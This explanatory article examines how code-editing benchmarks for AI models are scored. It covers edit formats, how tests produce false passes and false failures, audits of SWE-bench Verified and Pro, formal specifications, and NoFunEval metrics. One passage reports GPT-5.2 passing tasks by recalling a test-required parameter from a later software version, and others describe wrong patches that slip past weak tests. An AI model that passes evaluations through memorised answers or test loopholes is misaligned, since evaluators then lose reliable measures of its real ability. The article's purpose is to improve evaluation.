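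### Aider's two attempts

For each exercise, with no human help, Aider's harness

1. sends the instructions, the files and the rules of the edit format;
2. applies the reply, asking for a corrected copy if the edit is malformed;
3. runs the tests, and records a first-attempt pass if they all succeed;
4. otherwise sends the test errors, says that the tests are correct and must stay as they are, and asks the model to fix its code;
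5. applies the new edit and runs the tests again.

Aider's main score counts both attempts. Aider also publishes the first-attempt rate, which is often less than half the main score. The last column of the table gives the share of first-attempt failures that the model fixed on its second attempt.

| Model | First attempt | After second attempt | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 40.9% | 72.9% | 54% |
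| o3 | 36.9% | 79.6% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.1% | 64.0% | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 56.9% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.2% | 51.6% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 19.6% | 72.0% | 65% |

OpenAI's o4-mini solved six fewer exercises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the first attempt and 46 more after the second. The first-attempt rate is pass@1, but the final score is not pass@2, because the model gets the test errors from its first attempt before making its second. The final score better reflects the experience of someone who runs the tests and pastes the errors back. Those errors may also reveal details that the instructions left out, such as the exact wording of a message that a test expects.

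In the third row, R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, works out the solution and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the edits. The pair solved 61 exercises on the first attempt and 144 after the second, compared with 60 and 128 for R1 alone. The pair never sent a malformed edit, but this can account for at most seven of the 16 extra solutions, because R1 alone sent malformed edits in only seven exercises.

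### Why one Qwen model has two scores

When Aider launched Polyglot in December 2024, it listed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 8.0%. The 2025 paper that introduced NextCoder, a set of models fine-tuned for editing, lists the same model at 16.4%. Both scores appear on Aider's full leaderboard, which includes two runs of the model, four days apart.

| | 22 December 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
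| Edit format | search-and-replace | whole file |
| Solved on first attempt | 10 (4.4%) | 11 (4.9%) |
| Solved after second attempt | 18 (8.0%) | 37 (16.4%) |
| Exercises with a malformed reply | 64 | 1 |

Aider reports a correct-format rate of 71.6% for the search-and-replace run, meaning that the model sent no malformed edits in 161 of 225 exercises. This rate doesn't directly measure the share of replies that were well formed. Across the other 64 exercises, the model sent 148 malformed replies.

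The edit format is the most likely cause of the gap. The two runs had almost equal scores after the first attempt, but on the second the model repaired 26 exercises in the whole-file run and eight in the search-and-replace run. This may be because the model mostly fills in a short stub on the first attempt, so it has little old text to quote, while on the second it has to quote its own longer code exactly.

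The runs may differ in other ways, though. The first used the hosting company Hyperbolic, and the leaderboard doesn't name the host for the second. Hosts can affect scores. On Aider's older Python benchmark, the same Qwen model using search-and-replace blocks scored 71.4% through one host and 65.4% through another, with correct-format rates of 94.7% and 84.2%. Malformed edits could still explain the 19-exercise gap between the two scores, since the model sent them in more than a quarter of the exercises.

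### How far the format moves other scores

Some OpenAI models show the gap too. In the Polyglot results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, GPT-4o scored 30.7% with whole files and 18.2% with search-and-replace blocks, and o3-mini scored 66.7% and 60.4%. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to follow diff formats, scored 51.6% and 52.9%. It beat GPT-4o by 21 points with whole files and by 35 with search-and-replace blocks. OpenAI's headline claim that GPT-4.1 more than doubled GPT-4o's score holds only for the second format, in which GPT-4o was weak.

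GPT-4o's malformed edits can't fully explain its loss. Aider's record of the 18.2% run shows malformed replies in only 11 exercises, but the gap between the formats is 28 exercises. Some of the gap may be chance or a difference between runs. If not, the format must also have led the model to write worse code in edits that applied cleanly.

Cheng and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by fine-tuning copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on the same examples in different formats. Across several editing benchmarks, the average pass rate was 57.1% for the whole-file copy and 33.2% for the unified-diff copy. Adding line numbers to the code the model saw raised the unified-diff figure only to 37.7%. Diffs that located each change by its surrounding text reached 54.4%, and diffs that always rewrote complete functions reached 57.3%. The researchers attribute these differences to models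 learning mostly from complete, well-formed code, which makes fragments unnatural for them to write.

*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) separates writing an edit from working out what to change. It gives models both the old and the new code and has them write only the diff. The harness could parse 99% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's unified diffs and apply 49%, but only 23% produced the right file. With search-and-replace blocks, 68% did. The same model wrote the malformed edits on Aider's leaderboard, so much of its trouble there probably came from writing out the edits rather than working out what to change.

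Their results also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4.1 produced the right file 34% of the time when the prompt only asked for a unified diff, and 76% when it also described the format. Without the description, GPT-4.1 often used a different patch format that OpenAI had trained it to write.

No format works best for every model. GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that test, scored 50% with unified diffs and 7% with search-and-replace blocks. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports a similar result for GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 61% with unified diffs and 20% with search-and-replace blocks on 89 tasks that tend to make a model leave out code.

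*I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, by the security researcher Can Bölük (_can1357, 2026), reports the largest swing. Bölük put bugs into files from React, a popular JavaScript library, and had 16 models fix them with three edit tools. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks using the patch format of OpenAI's Codex and 68.3% using Bölük's own format, in which the harness labels each line with a short code and the model uses the codes to pick which lines to change, without quoting them. Bölük had an interest in the result, and the test covers one kind of bug-fixing in one language. It also judged a fix by comparing the file with the original, which can reject a correct fix that looks different. But that rule applied to every format, so it can't explain a tenfold difference.

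### What a benchmark has to publish

To reproduce a pass rate, another laboratory needs the model's exact version and settings, including how much reasoning the developer allowed and, for an open model, which host ran it. It also needs the full prompt, including the code, the edit format, the rules for edits that don't match, the number of attempts, and what the model saw between attempts. Finally, it needs the version of the harness that produced the score.

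Aider's leaderboard comes close. Each entry lists the edit format, the command, the date, the number of malformed replies and the version of Aider's code. But many of the version labels end in "dirty", Git's mark for code with changes not yet saved to the project's history. The 8.0% Qwen run has this mark, so its label doesn't fully identify the code that ran. Versions can matter even when the model and format stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 102 exercises in December 2024 and 116 in January 2025, though chance may explain part of that rise. Chi and colleagues print EDIT-Bench's prompts in full, name the service they used to reach each model and list their settings.

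### Whether format errors should count

A programmer gets nothing from an edit their tool can't apply, however good the idea behind it, which is a strong reason to count a malformed edit as a failure. Developers can also train models to follow a format, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

The edit format is part of the harness, and the maker of a coding tool can change it. Codex uses OpenAI's patch format, Claude Code replaces exact text, and Cursor uses a separate model to merge a draft edit into the file. A model's failure in one format is weak evidence of how it would do in the others. In Bölük's test, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, so a score based on those patches would mostly measure how well Grok 4 knew a format designed for a competitor's models.

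Which count to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing a model for a particular tool should count every format failure, using that tool's format. Someone testing whether a model can work out the right change should let it use the format it handles best, which for short files is often the whole file. Aider roughly follows the second approach, choosing the best format for well-known models and whole files for the rest. The drawback is that its ranking mixes models that need to rewrite the whole file with models that can edit a large file with little output. Publishing the correct-format rate beside the pass rate helps, but GPT-4o's results suggest that it can miss more than half of the amount by which a format lowers a model's score. Running each model in both formats, as OpenAI did, measures that reduction directly.

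## Writing tests that decide pass or fail

After the harness applies an edit, the tests alone determine whether it passes. They can pass a wrong edit (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false failure). Audits from 2026 found many errors of both kinds, even in test suites that experienced programmers had already checked.

### Building a suite

The request in the `moving_average` example is "The last average is missing, please fix it". A careful author can build tests for it in five steps.

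1. Write a test for what the request asks, such as `moving_average([2, 4, 6], 2) == [3, 5]`. Working from the request, and not from the reference solution, makes it less likely that the tests demand something only that solution does.
2. Run the tests on the original code, where at least one must fail, and on the reference solution, where all must pass. If they all pass on the original, a model could score by changing nothing. If one fails on the reference, either the test or the reference is wrong.
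3. Measure line coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests, and add tests for lines that never run.
4. Add pass-to-pass tests for behaviour that an edit could break, such as `moving_average([], 2) == []`.
5. Write some correct solutions in other ways, such as the version with a running total, and check that they pass too.

Line coverage identifies code that no test runs, but it can't show that a test would catch a wrong result. The single test in step 1 runs every line of the function, yet the wrong fix that loops `len(values) - 1` times passes it.

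The pass-to-pass tests guard against a different mistake. Suppose a model leaves the faulty loop as it is and adds one line after it:

```python
    result.append(sum(values[-window:]) / window)
```

The missing last average appears, and the test in step 1 passes. But an empty list now gives `[0.0]` instead of `[]`.

### How three editing benchmarks did it

CanItEdit comes closest to this procedure. Cassano and colleagues wrote the tests before the reference solution, which makes it harder to copy the solution's quirks into them. Besides ordinary unit tests, they used property-based tests, which generate many inputs and check a rule that must hold for all of them, and mocks, which are stand-ins for things like a web server. They then checked automatically that each suite ran every line, passed on the reference solution and failed on the original code. They also reviewed the tests by hand.

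CodeEditorBench has more tests, with an average of 44 per task and a range from 8 to 446. Some of its contest problems came with fewer than eight tests or none for extreme inputs, so Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 and two other models write more. The researchers kept only the inputs, because a model might get the answers wrong, and ran a known solution to produce the expected outputs. This method is practical for thousands of tasks, but it treats the known solution's output as the only correct answer, which is a problem when a request allows several. Contest problems usually specify the exact output, so the risk is smaller for them than for everyday requests.

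EDIT-Bench doesn't publish reference solutions, so Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur made their own to measure its test coverage. For each problem, they picked a model that had passed every test and regenerated its answer until one passed again. This gave them solutions to 93 of the 108 problems, and 91 of those ran in their setup.

| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
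| Median coverage of the whole file | 100% | 40% |
| Published check on original and reference code | yes | no |

Fourteen EDIT-Bench problems have a single test. The 40% coverage figure looks worse than it is, because the files come from real projects and most of a file may have nothing to do with the request. Median coverage of only the lines that the edit changed was 85.7%. But 39 of the 91 suites covered less than 75% of those lines, and 11 covered none.

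Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort these 39 suites by the reason for their low coverage. In 35, the test writers had chosen a method that runs little of the code, such as searching the source text for a certain call. The researchers confirmed by hand that the other four were simply inadequate. They also found that 59% of the 39 suites would miss changes outside the region the user wanted edited. In one problem, the user asks for dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the layers, so a model that adds them but also changes the size of the network's filters still passes.

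The 59% figure applies only to suites with low coverage, and it relies on a model's labels. It amounts to 23 of the 91 suites, about a quarter. That is still a lot for a benchmark of editing, because leaving the rest of the code alone is a large part of the task.

### Eleven problems that no model could pass

EDIT-Bench has 15 problems that none of the 40 models Chi and colleagues tested could solve. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur examined what the 12 best models had written for each of these problems and concluded that the benchmark was at fault in 11 of the 15.

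Some of these problems were broken from the start. In one, the test program stops before any check runs because a library is missing. In another, the harness never copies a file that the code needs. A third has a test that treats 5 as equal to 1² + 1² + 1² + 2², which is 7, and seven models failed it by giving the right answer. A fourth requires errors to be logged, but its test searches the code for the exact text `traceback.format_exc()`, so it rejected one model's solution that used the method Python's own guidance recommends.

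A reference solution would have exposed the first three faults at once, because it would have failed too. It might not have exposed the fourth, since its author could easily have typed the phrase the test checks for. Only a second correct solution, written differently, reveals that kind of fault.

In one of the four fair problems, models had to make some code asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting for a reply from the internet. Ten of the 12 models added the right keywords, but none replaced the web request that made the program wait.

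Eleven of the 108 problems are impossible, which caps the score at about 90% but doesn't affect the ranking, because every model fails them. Faulty tests do more harm when some models pass them with guesses or memorized answers, as happened with SWE-bench.

### Tests taken from a project's history

Each SWE-bench task uses the tests that the project's programmers added when they fixed the problem, plus the project's older tests to catch regressions. The programmers wrote the new tests to confirm that their own fix worked, so these tests may reject a different correct fix or accept a plausible wrong one.

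To remove the bad tasks, OpenAI had experienced software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software problems, and developers soon reported their scores on it with each new model. Researchers have measured both kinds of error most thoroughly on SWE-bench Verified, because patches (edits) from so many systems are public for the same 500 tasks.

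### How many wrong edits pass

The 2023 study that lowered HumanEval pass rates by 19% to 29% did so by giving the benchmark about 80 times as many tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the request, the reference solution and the existing tests, and writes new tests. It loosens tests that seem tied to the reference solution, such as one that checks the exact wording of an error message. A program then works out which lines the change affects or depends on, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run.

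The second stage uses mutants, copies of the reference solution with a subtle change. The model tries to write mutants that contain a mistake but still pass the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements determines whether each mutant is really wrong. GPT-5 then writes a test to reject any wrong mutant that passes the strengthened suite, and loosens any test that a harmless mutant fails.

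The researchers ran the finished suites on 11,041 patches from the 30 best systems, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the leading system fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. The plain new tests accounted for 10.3 points of the average drop. Covering more lines added only one more point, while the mutants added about three, which again suggests that it is much easier for a test to run a line than to check it.

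In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) also alter the reference solution. Their system, PROBE, makes small mechanical changes, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and has GPT-5-mini write subtler ones. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version passed all the original tests. This shows how easily a wrong edit could pass, but doesn't measure how often models write such edits. To measure that, they had GPT-5-mini write tests that the reference passes and an altered version fails.

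PROBE then tries to automate the fifth step of the procedure. It rewrites the reference solution without changing its behavior, for instance by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and drops any test that a rewrite fails. This filter and a final check by a model removed 23% of the candidate tests. The remaining 1,014 tests, across 211 tasks, lowered the scores of the top ten systems by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

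*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fall in pass rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, a model then searched for a new test that the patch would fail and the reference solution would pass. This lowered the pass rate to 58.2%. The paper describes this as overturning 26.8% of the passing patches, but 26.8 is the fall in percentage points across all the tasks. The search overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%.

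| Method | Source of the patches | Passing patches rejected | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS | top 30 systems | 19.8% | 14.6 points on average |
| PROBE | top 10 systems | 8.5% | 6.6 points on average |
| SWE-Proof's auditor | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 26.8 points |

The 8.5% comes from dividing PROBE's 329 rejections by the roughly 3,850 patches that its ten systems had passed.

The figures vary partly because the methods count different things as wrong. A test that separates a patch from the reference proves only that they differ, and they may differ on something the request left open. SWE-Proof's auditor needed only such a test to count a patch as wrong, so its figure probably includes harmless differences. An example in *SWE-ABS* is debatable for the same reason. The request was to hand a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold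 only text. The reference converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that skip this step fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention non-text passwords.

PROBE is the method designed most carefully to avoid such cases. Two of its authors checked a sample of 66 rejections and found all of them justified, with one possible exception. But PROBE has new tests for fewer than half of the tasks, so it must miss some wrong patches. When Li and colleagues ran an older method, UTBoost, on the same patches, it rejected 129, and PROBE had caught only 14 of those. The true share of wrong patches among those that pass is therefore probably above 8.5%, and 20% is plausible.

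### How many correct edits fail

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision with an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks.

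- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for diagrams to show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the request never mentions, so a solution that names its function differently fails before any check runs.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the request didn't describe. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
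- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

When tests check for details that the request leaves out, a model that has seen the answer has an advantage. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests need a parameter named `edit_only`, which the request doesn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities".

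OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best model's pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks work properly, that model must be passing many broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that miss incomplete fixes, and in others a model may guess or recall what the tests require.

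OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) rated every task in both benchmarks. They showed two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, only the request and the new tests. They asked each model to consider competent developers who had read the request but not the tests, and to judge whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. A task counted as overspecified only if both models judged that some correct fix would fail. On tasks that people had already labelled, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

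It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date field on a web form crashes if someone enters an enormous year. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly `"0-0-0"`. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the tests. On average, the top 30 systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

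A low success rate could just mean that the flagged tasks are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu repaired the tests and regraded old patches. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen only the test requirements that the request had not specified. The repaired tests still had to fail on the original code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed on flagged tasks, 1,331 (61%) passed the repaired tests.

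Loosening a test lets more patches through, whether or not the test was too strict. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had the model loosen one requirement in tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tasks then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. The researchers read some of them, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

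If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the repaired test no longer checks. This possible gain is similar in size to the drop that SWE-ABS measured. The two errors may partly cancel in an average score, but they won't cancel equally for every system. Each study found that correcting its error changed the rank of nearly all 30 systems.

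### What pass-to-pass tests catch

People and models both commonly break working code when they edit it. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a 2011 study in which 14.8% to 24.4% of human fixes introduced regressions. They also found that when an EDIT-Bench task asked for a method to save a table, five of the 12 best models also deleted the existing method for printing it.

In Aggarwal and Hu's data on SWE-bench Verified, the top systems produced 812 failed patches on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and about half of those patches failed at least one pass-to-pass test. On flagged tasks, only about a tenth of failed patches did. This supports the claim that many failures on flagged tasks are unfair, since those patches usually passed every pass-to-pass test and failed only the new tests.

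Tests still miss some regressions. One task from the web framework Django requires changing the format of the text returned by the function `escape()`. Another function, `urlize()`, reads that text when it turns web addresses into links, so the reference solution updates both. The system Trae changed only `escape()`, which broke `urlize()`, but no existing test ran the two functions one after the other. PROBE adds a test that runs them in sequence, and Trae's patch fails it.

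Pass-to-pass tests can also preserve accidental behavior. With a window of zero, the original `moving_average` stops with Python's division-by-zero error, while the longer rewrite reports an invalid value, which is more helpful. A pass-to-pass test for the old error would reject the rewrite, which is right only if another part of the program depends on that error. The request doesn't show whether any part does, but a search through the rest of the program might.

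### Why more tests cut both ways

A suite passes an edit only if every test does. Adding a test can therefore turn a pass into a failure, but never a failure into a pass. If A(T) is the set of edits that a suite T accepts, then for any new test t

A(T ∪ {t}) ⊆ A(T)

Adding tests to a suite can never increase the number of false passes or reduce the number of false failures. Here are four edits to `moving_average`, with each row adding one test to the suite. The one-line fix and the running-total rewrite are correct, and the other two edits are wrong.

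| Test added | One-line fix | Running total | Loop to `len(values) - 1` | Extra line after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[2, 4, 6]`, window 2 | pass | pass | false pass | false pass |
| `[3, 3, 3, 3]`, window 3 | pass | pass | fail | false pass |
| `[]`, window 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| `[0.7, 0.1, 0.2]`, window 2 | pass | false failure | fail | fail |

The first three tests together separate the edits perfectly. The fourth, which an author might add for thoroughness, can fail a correct edit. Its exact answers are 0.4 and 0.15, but computers store most decimal fractions approximately, and the reference solution returns 0.39999999999999997 and 0.15000000000000002. If the author copies those numbers into the test, the reference passes. The rewrite fails because it adds and subtracts in a different order and returns 0.15 as its second average, even though that is slightly closer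 to the exact answer.

The fix is to accept any answer within, say, a billionth of the right one, which keeps the decimal test without rejecting the rewrite. To reduce both errors, an author has to add tests in some places and loosen them in others, and needs to try the tests on both wrong edits and varied correct ones to see which change is necessary.

Adding tests caused false failures in SWE-ABS, even though its method includes steps to loosen the tests. Yu and colleagues inspected their new suites by hand and found tests tied too closely to the reference solution in 53 of the 500 tasks. They corrected these tests before calculating their main results. Leaving out those 53 tasks would have lowered the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

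*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off directly. Each of 12 AI systems read a request and wrote a test suite, which the researchers ran on dozens of correct and incorrect patches for the same task. The dataset has 82,579 patches for 619 tasks.

| Test writer | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
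| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at rejecting wrong patches, but its test suites also rejected half of the correct ones. In 59.3% of tasks, its suites met the second step of the procedure by failing on the original code and passing on the reference. They judged every patch correctly in only 9.2% of tasks, and no other system did better. Passing the usual check is therefore weak evidence that a suite will correctly judge edits its author hasn't seen.

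These figures are also flawed, because Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. They removed tasks whose official tests looked weak or too strict, but some of the remaining disagreements are matters of opinion. In one task, the official tests check the order of some network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's suite ignored the order but required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't require. The request specifies neither the order nor the error.

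### Repairing a task instead of dropping it

SWE-bench Verified dropped faulty tasks, but a builder with few tasks to choose from may prefer to repair them. *Longtail-SWE* describes one way to do this. A model attempts the task, and a second model judges from the attempt whether the solver or the task was at fault. If the task was at fault, a third model revises the tests or adds the missing requirement to the request. After a change to the tests, the builders run the stored attempts again, which takes little compute. After a change to the request, they need new attempts, because the stored ones were made without the new requirement. Tasks took about four rounds on average.

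Even then, a final audit using 5,688 stored attempts removed 35 of the 237 tasks. Repair also depends heavily on models to judge what a request means, so if the judges all misread a request in the same way, no round of repair would catch the mistake. *Longtail-SWE* reduces that risk by requiring three different judge models to accept each task.

### Would formal specifications settle it?

Since no finite set of tests can cover every input, one might replace the tests with a proof. A formal specification states in logic what the code must do, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code does it for every allowed input. For `moving_average`, with n values v₁ to vₙ and a window w of at least 1, the specification could be that the result has max(0, n − w + 1) entries and that entry i is

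(vᵢ + … + vᵢ₊w₋₁) / w

Both wrong edits violate this, regardless of which inputs a test author thought of, and both correct edits satisfy it if the arithmetic is exact.

Ma and colleagues built such specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Models wrote each specification and rewrote the reference solution in a language the verifier can check. The verifier had to accept the rewritten solution and reject the original faulty code, and other models then looked for mistakes in the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 solved about 95% of the tasks when it received the finished specification along with the request, up from 85% without it.

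Real requests don't come with a specification, though, so someone has to write one. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own, it did no better than with no specification. Other models audited the specifications it wrote from the request and the code, and passed only 56% of them. Most of the rejected ones described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest, as a thin test suite does.

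The specifications that did help came from a process that could see the reference solution and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues designed them so that any solution that satisfies them also passes those tests. Where a test requires an arbitrary detail, such as the string `"0-0-0"`, the specification has to require it too, so checking fixes by proof would reject the same correct fixes that the test rejects. Part of the rise from 85% to 95% therefore probably comes from telling the model details that the request had left out. Aggarwal and Hu propose measuring this by adding the missing requirements to the request in ordinary words and seeing how many more tasks models solve.

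A proof also covers a translation of the code rather than the original. SWE-bench's projects are written in ordinary Python, so Ma and colleagues had to check separately that each translated solution behaves like the real one, by running both on at least 100,000 generated inputs and having models compare them. The formula for `moving_average` also doesn't match the real code exactly, because it describes exact numbers and Python's floating-point numbers are approximate.

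Some edits give a specification nothing to describe because they don't change what the program does. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, all three of their verifiers failed on 22. Most of those 22 changes only renamed or moved code.

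## Scoring edits that tests cannot decide

Some users ask for edits to how a program runs or reads rather than what it outputs, such as making an app use less memory, a page load sooner or a tangled function readable. Tests that check outputs usually pass before and after such an edit, whether or not it helped. Most of these qualities also come in degrees, so there is no natural cutoff for passing.

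*NoFunEval* (Singhal, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) collects 397 edit tasks of this kind in five groups. No single oracle works for all five, so the benchmark uses three kinds of score.

| Group | Tasks | Source of the code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency (response time) | 47 | changes to Android apps | DiffBLEU |
| Resource use (memory, bandwidth, energy) | 51 | changes to Android apps | DiffBLEU |
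| Runtime | 113 | solutions to contest problems | average speedup |
| Maintainability | 145 | Python files from public projects | CodeQL verdict × DiffBLEU |
| Security | 41 | code written by GitHub Copilot | CodeQL verdict × DiffBLEU |

The Android tasks started as 931 changes that two earlier studies had found in public project histories. Singhal and colleagues kept only changes to a single short file with a licence that allows reuse, which left 114. They dropped 11 that didn't match their descriptions and set five aside as examples for prompts. The reference solutions are the app programmers' own changes.

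The runtime tasks come from PIE, a dataset that pairs slow and fast programs for the same problem. The researchers kept pairs with at least two tests and a speed difference too large to be due to chance, and checked by hand that the edit accounted for the speedup.

The other two groups depend on CodeQL, a static-analysis tool that searches code for patterns known to cause problems. For maintainability, the researchers picked 29 CodeQL checks and took five flagged files for each. For security, they took programs that Copilot had written for a 2022 study and that CodeQL found to be vulnerable. They wrote the reference solutions for both groups by hand.

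"Make this faster" gives a model little guidance, so each task has four prompts, from a bare request to one with handwritten hints, such as which library to use. GPT-4's average speedup rose from 1.30 with the bare request to 2.38 with the hints.

### Comparing the changes and not the files

Measuring the latency or memory use of an Android app requires a suitable device and operating system, which differ from task to task. Singhal and colleagues decided this would be too expensive, so they compared the model's edit with the reference solution instead.

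Comparing whole files would not work. If the reference changes three lines of a 300-line file, a model that returns the file untouched has matched 99% of it. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025), a survey of metrics for automated code review, describes this problem with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. DiffBLEU, which comes from *CodePlan* (2023), avoids it by comparing only the changes. With c for the original code, r for the reference solution and c′ for the model's version,

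DiffBLEU = BLEU(Diff(c, r), Diff(c, c′))

An untouched file has an empty diff and scores 0, and a diff identical to the reference scores 1. In between, the usual BLEU formula applies:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single tokens in the model's diff that also occur in the reference diff, p₂ is the same share for runs of two tokens, and so on up to p₄. Each run in the reference can be matched only once. B penalises short diffs. It is 1 if the model's diff is at least as long as the reference diff, and otherwise e^(1 − R/M), where R and M are the lengths of the reference diff and the model's diff.

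### Speedup, and programs that are fast but wrong

For the runtime tasks, the harness runs the code on the task's test inputs 25 times and averages the runtimes. The speedup is the original program's time divided by the edited program's time, so 2 means twice as fast. If the edited program fails a test or runs slower than the original, the harness discards the edit and records a speedup of 1. The reference solutions average a speedup of 3.7.

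That rule gives no credit to a program that runs faster by skipping part of its work. In one of GPT-4's answers, the faster program printed a non-zero number whenever every element of the input was odd, where the original printed 0. But the average speedup doesn't show how often answers break the program. The first two columns of figures below come from Singhal and colleagues. The last column gives the average speedup that the working answers must have had if every broken answer counted as a speedup of 1.

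| Model and prompt | Average speedup | Answers that pass the tests | Speedup of working answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one example | 1.30 | 79.5% | 1.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hints | 1.77 | 48.0% | 2.61 |
| GPT-4, one example | 1.84 | 69.3% | 2.21 |
| GPT-4, hints | 2.38 | 59.2% | 3.33 |

With hints, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher, but more than half of its answers broke a program that had worked. The score counts a broken program as unedited, which is fair to users who have good tests, because they can discard the bad edit and lose only time. It is too generous for users without tests, who would get a fast program that gives wrong answers. The score also depends on the tests catching the fault, and some tasks may have only two tests.

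A single huge speedup can also inflate the average. If a model made one of the 113 programs 100 times faster and left the rest alone, its average would be 1.88.

### Three answers to one warning

An edit fails if CodeQL still reports the original problem. A missing warning is weak evidence of a good edit, because deleting the code also removes the warning. Singhal and colleagues therefore multiply the CodeQL result (0 for fail, 1 for pass) by DiffBLEU.

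The function below is adapted from an example in one of their prompts. It reads several files and returns each file's first line along with the rest:

```python
def read_tables(files):
    for file in files:
        lines = iter(file)
        header = next(lines)
        yield header, list(lines)
```

CodeQL's warning here is "Unguarded next in generator". If a file is empty, `next(lines)` has nothing to return and the function crashes. The reference solution catches the error and skips the file:

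```python
        try:
            header = next(lines)
        except StopIteration:
            continue
        yield header, list(lines)
```

A less common fix puts the work inside a loop, which runs once for a file with content and not at all for an empty one:

```python
        for header in lines:
            yield header, list(lines)
```

A third model deletes the line `header = next(lines)`. The warning disappears, but the function now crashes on every file because `header` is no longer defined.

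DiffBLEU compares only the changed lines, split into words and symbols, with each plus or minus sign counted as a token. The reference diff then has 23 tokens. The deletion has seven, all of which match, so only the length penalty lowers its score, to e^(1 − 23/7), or about 0.10. The loop scores 0.30 because 14 of its 29 tokens match, along with 10 of 28 pairs, seven of 27 triples and five of 26 runs of four.

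| Answer | Works? | CodeQL verdict | DiffBLEU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted line | no | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Loop | yes | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reference solution | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The binary verdict passes all three answers, including one that is wrong. The product removes almost all the credit for the deletion, as intended, but it also removes 70% of the credit for the loop, which is a correct fix. The loop's score ends up much closer to the broken function's than to the reference's.

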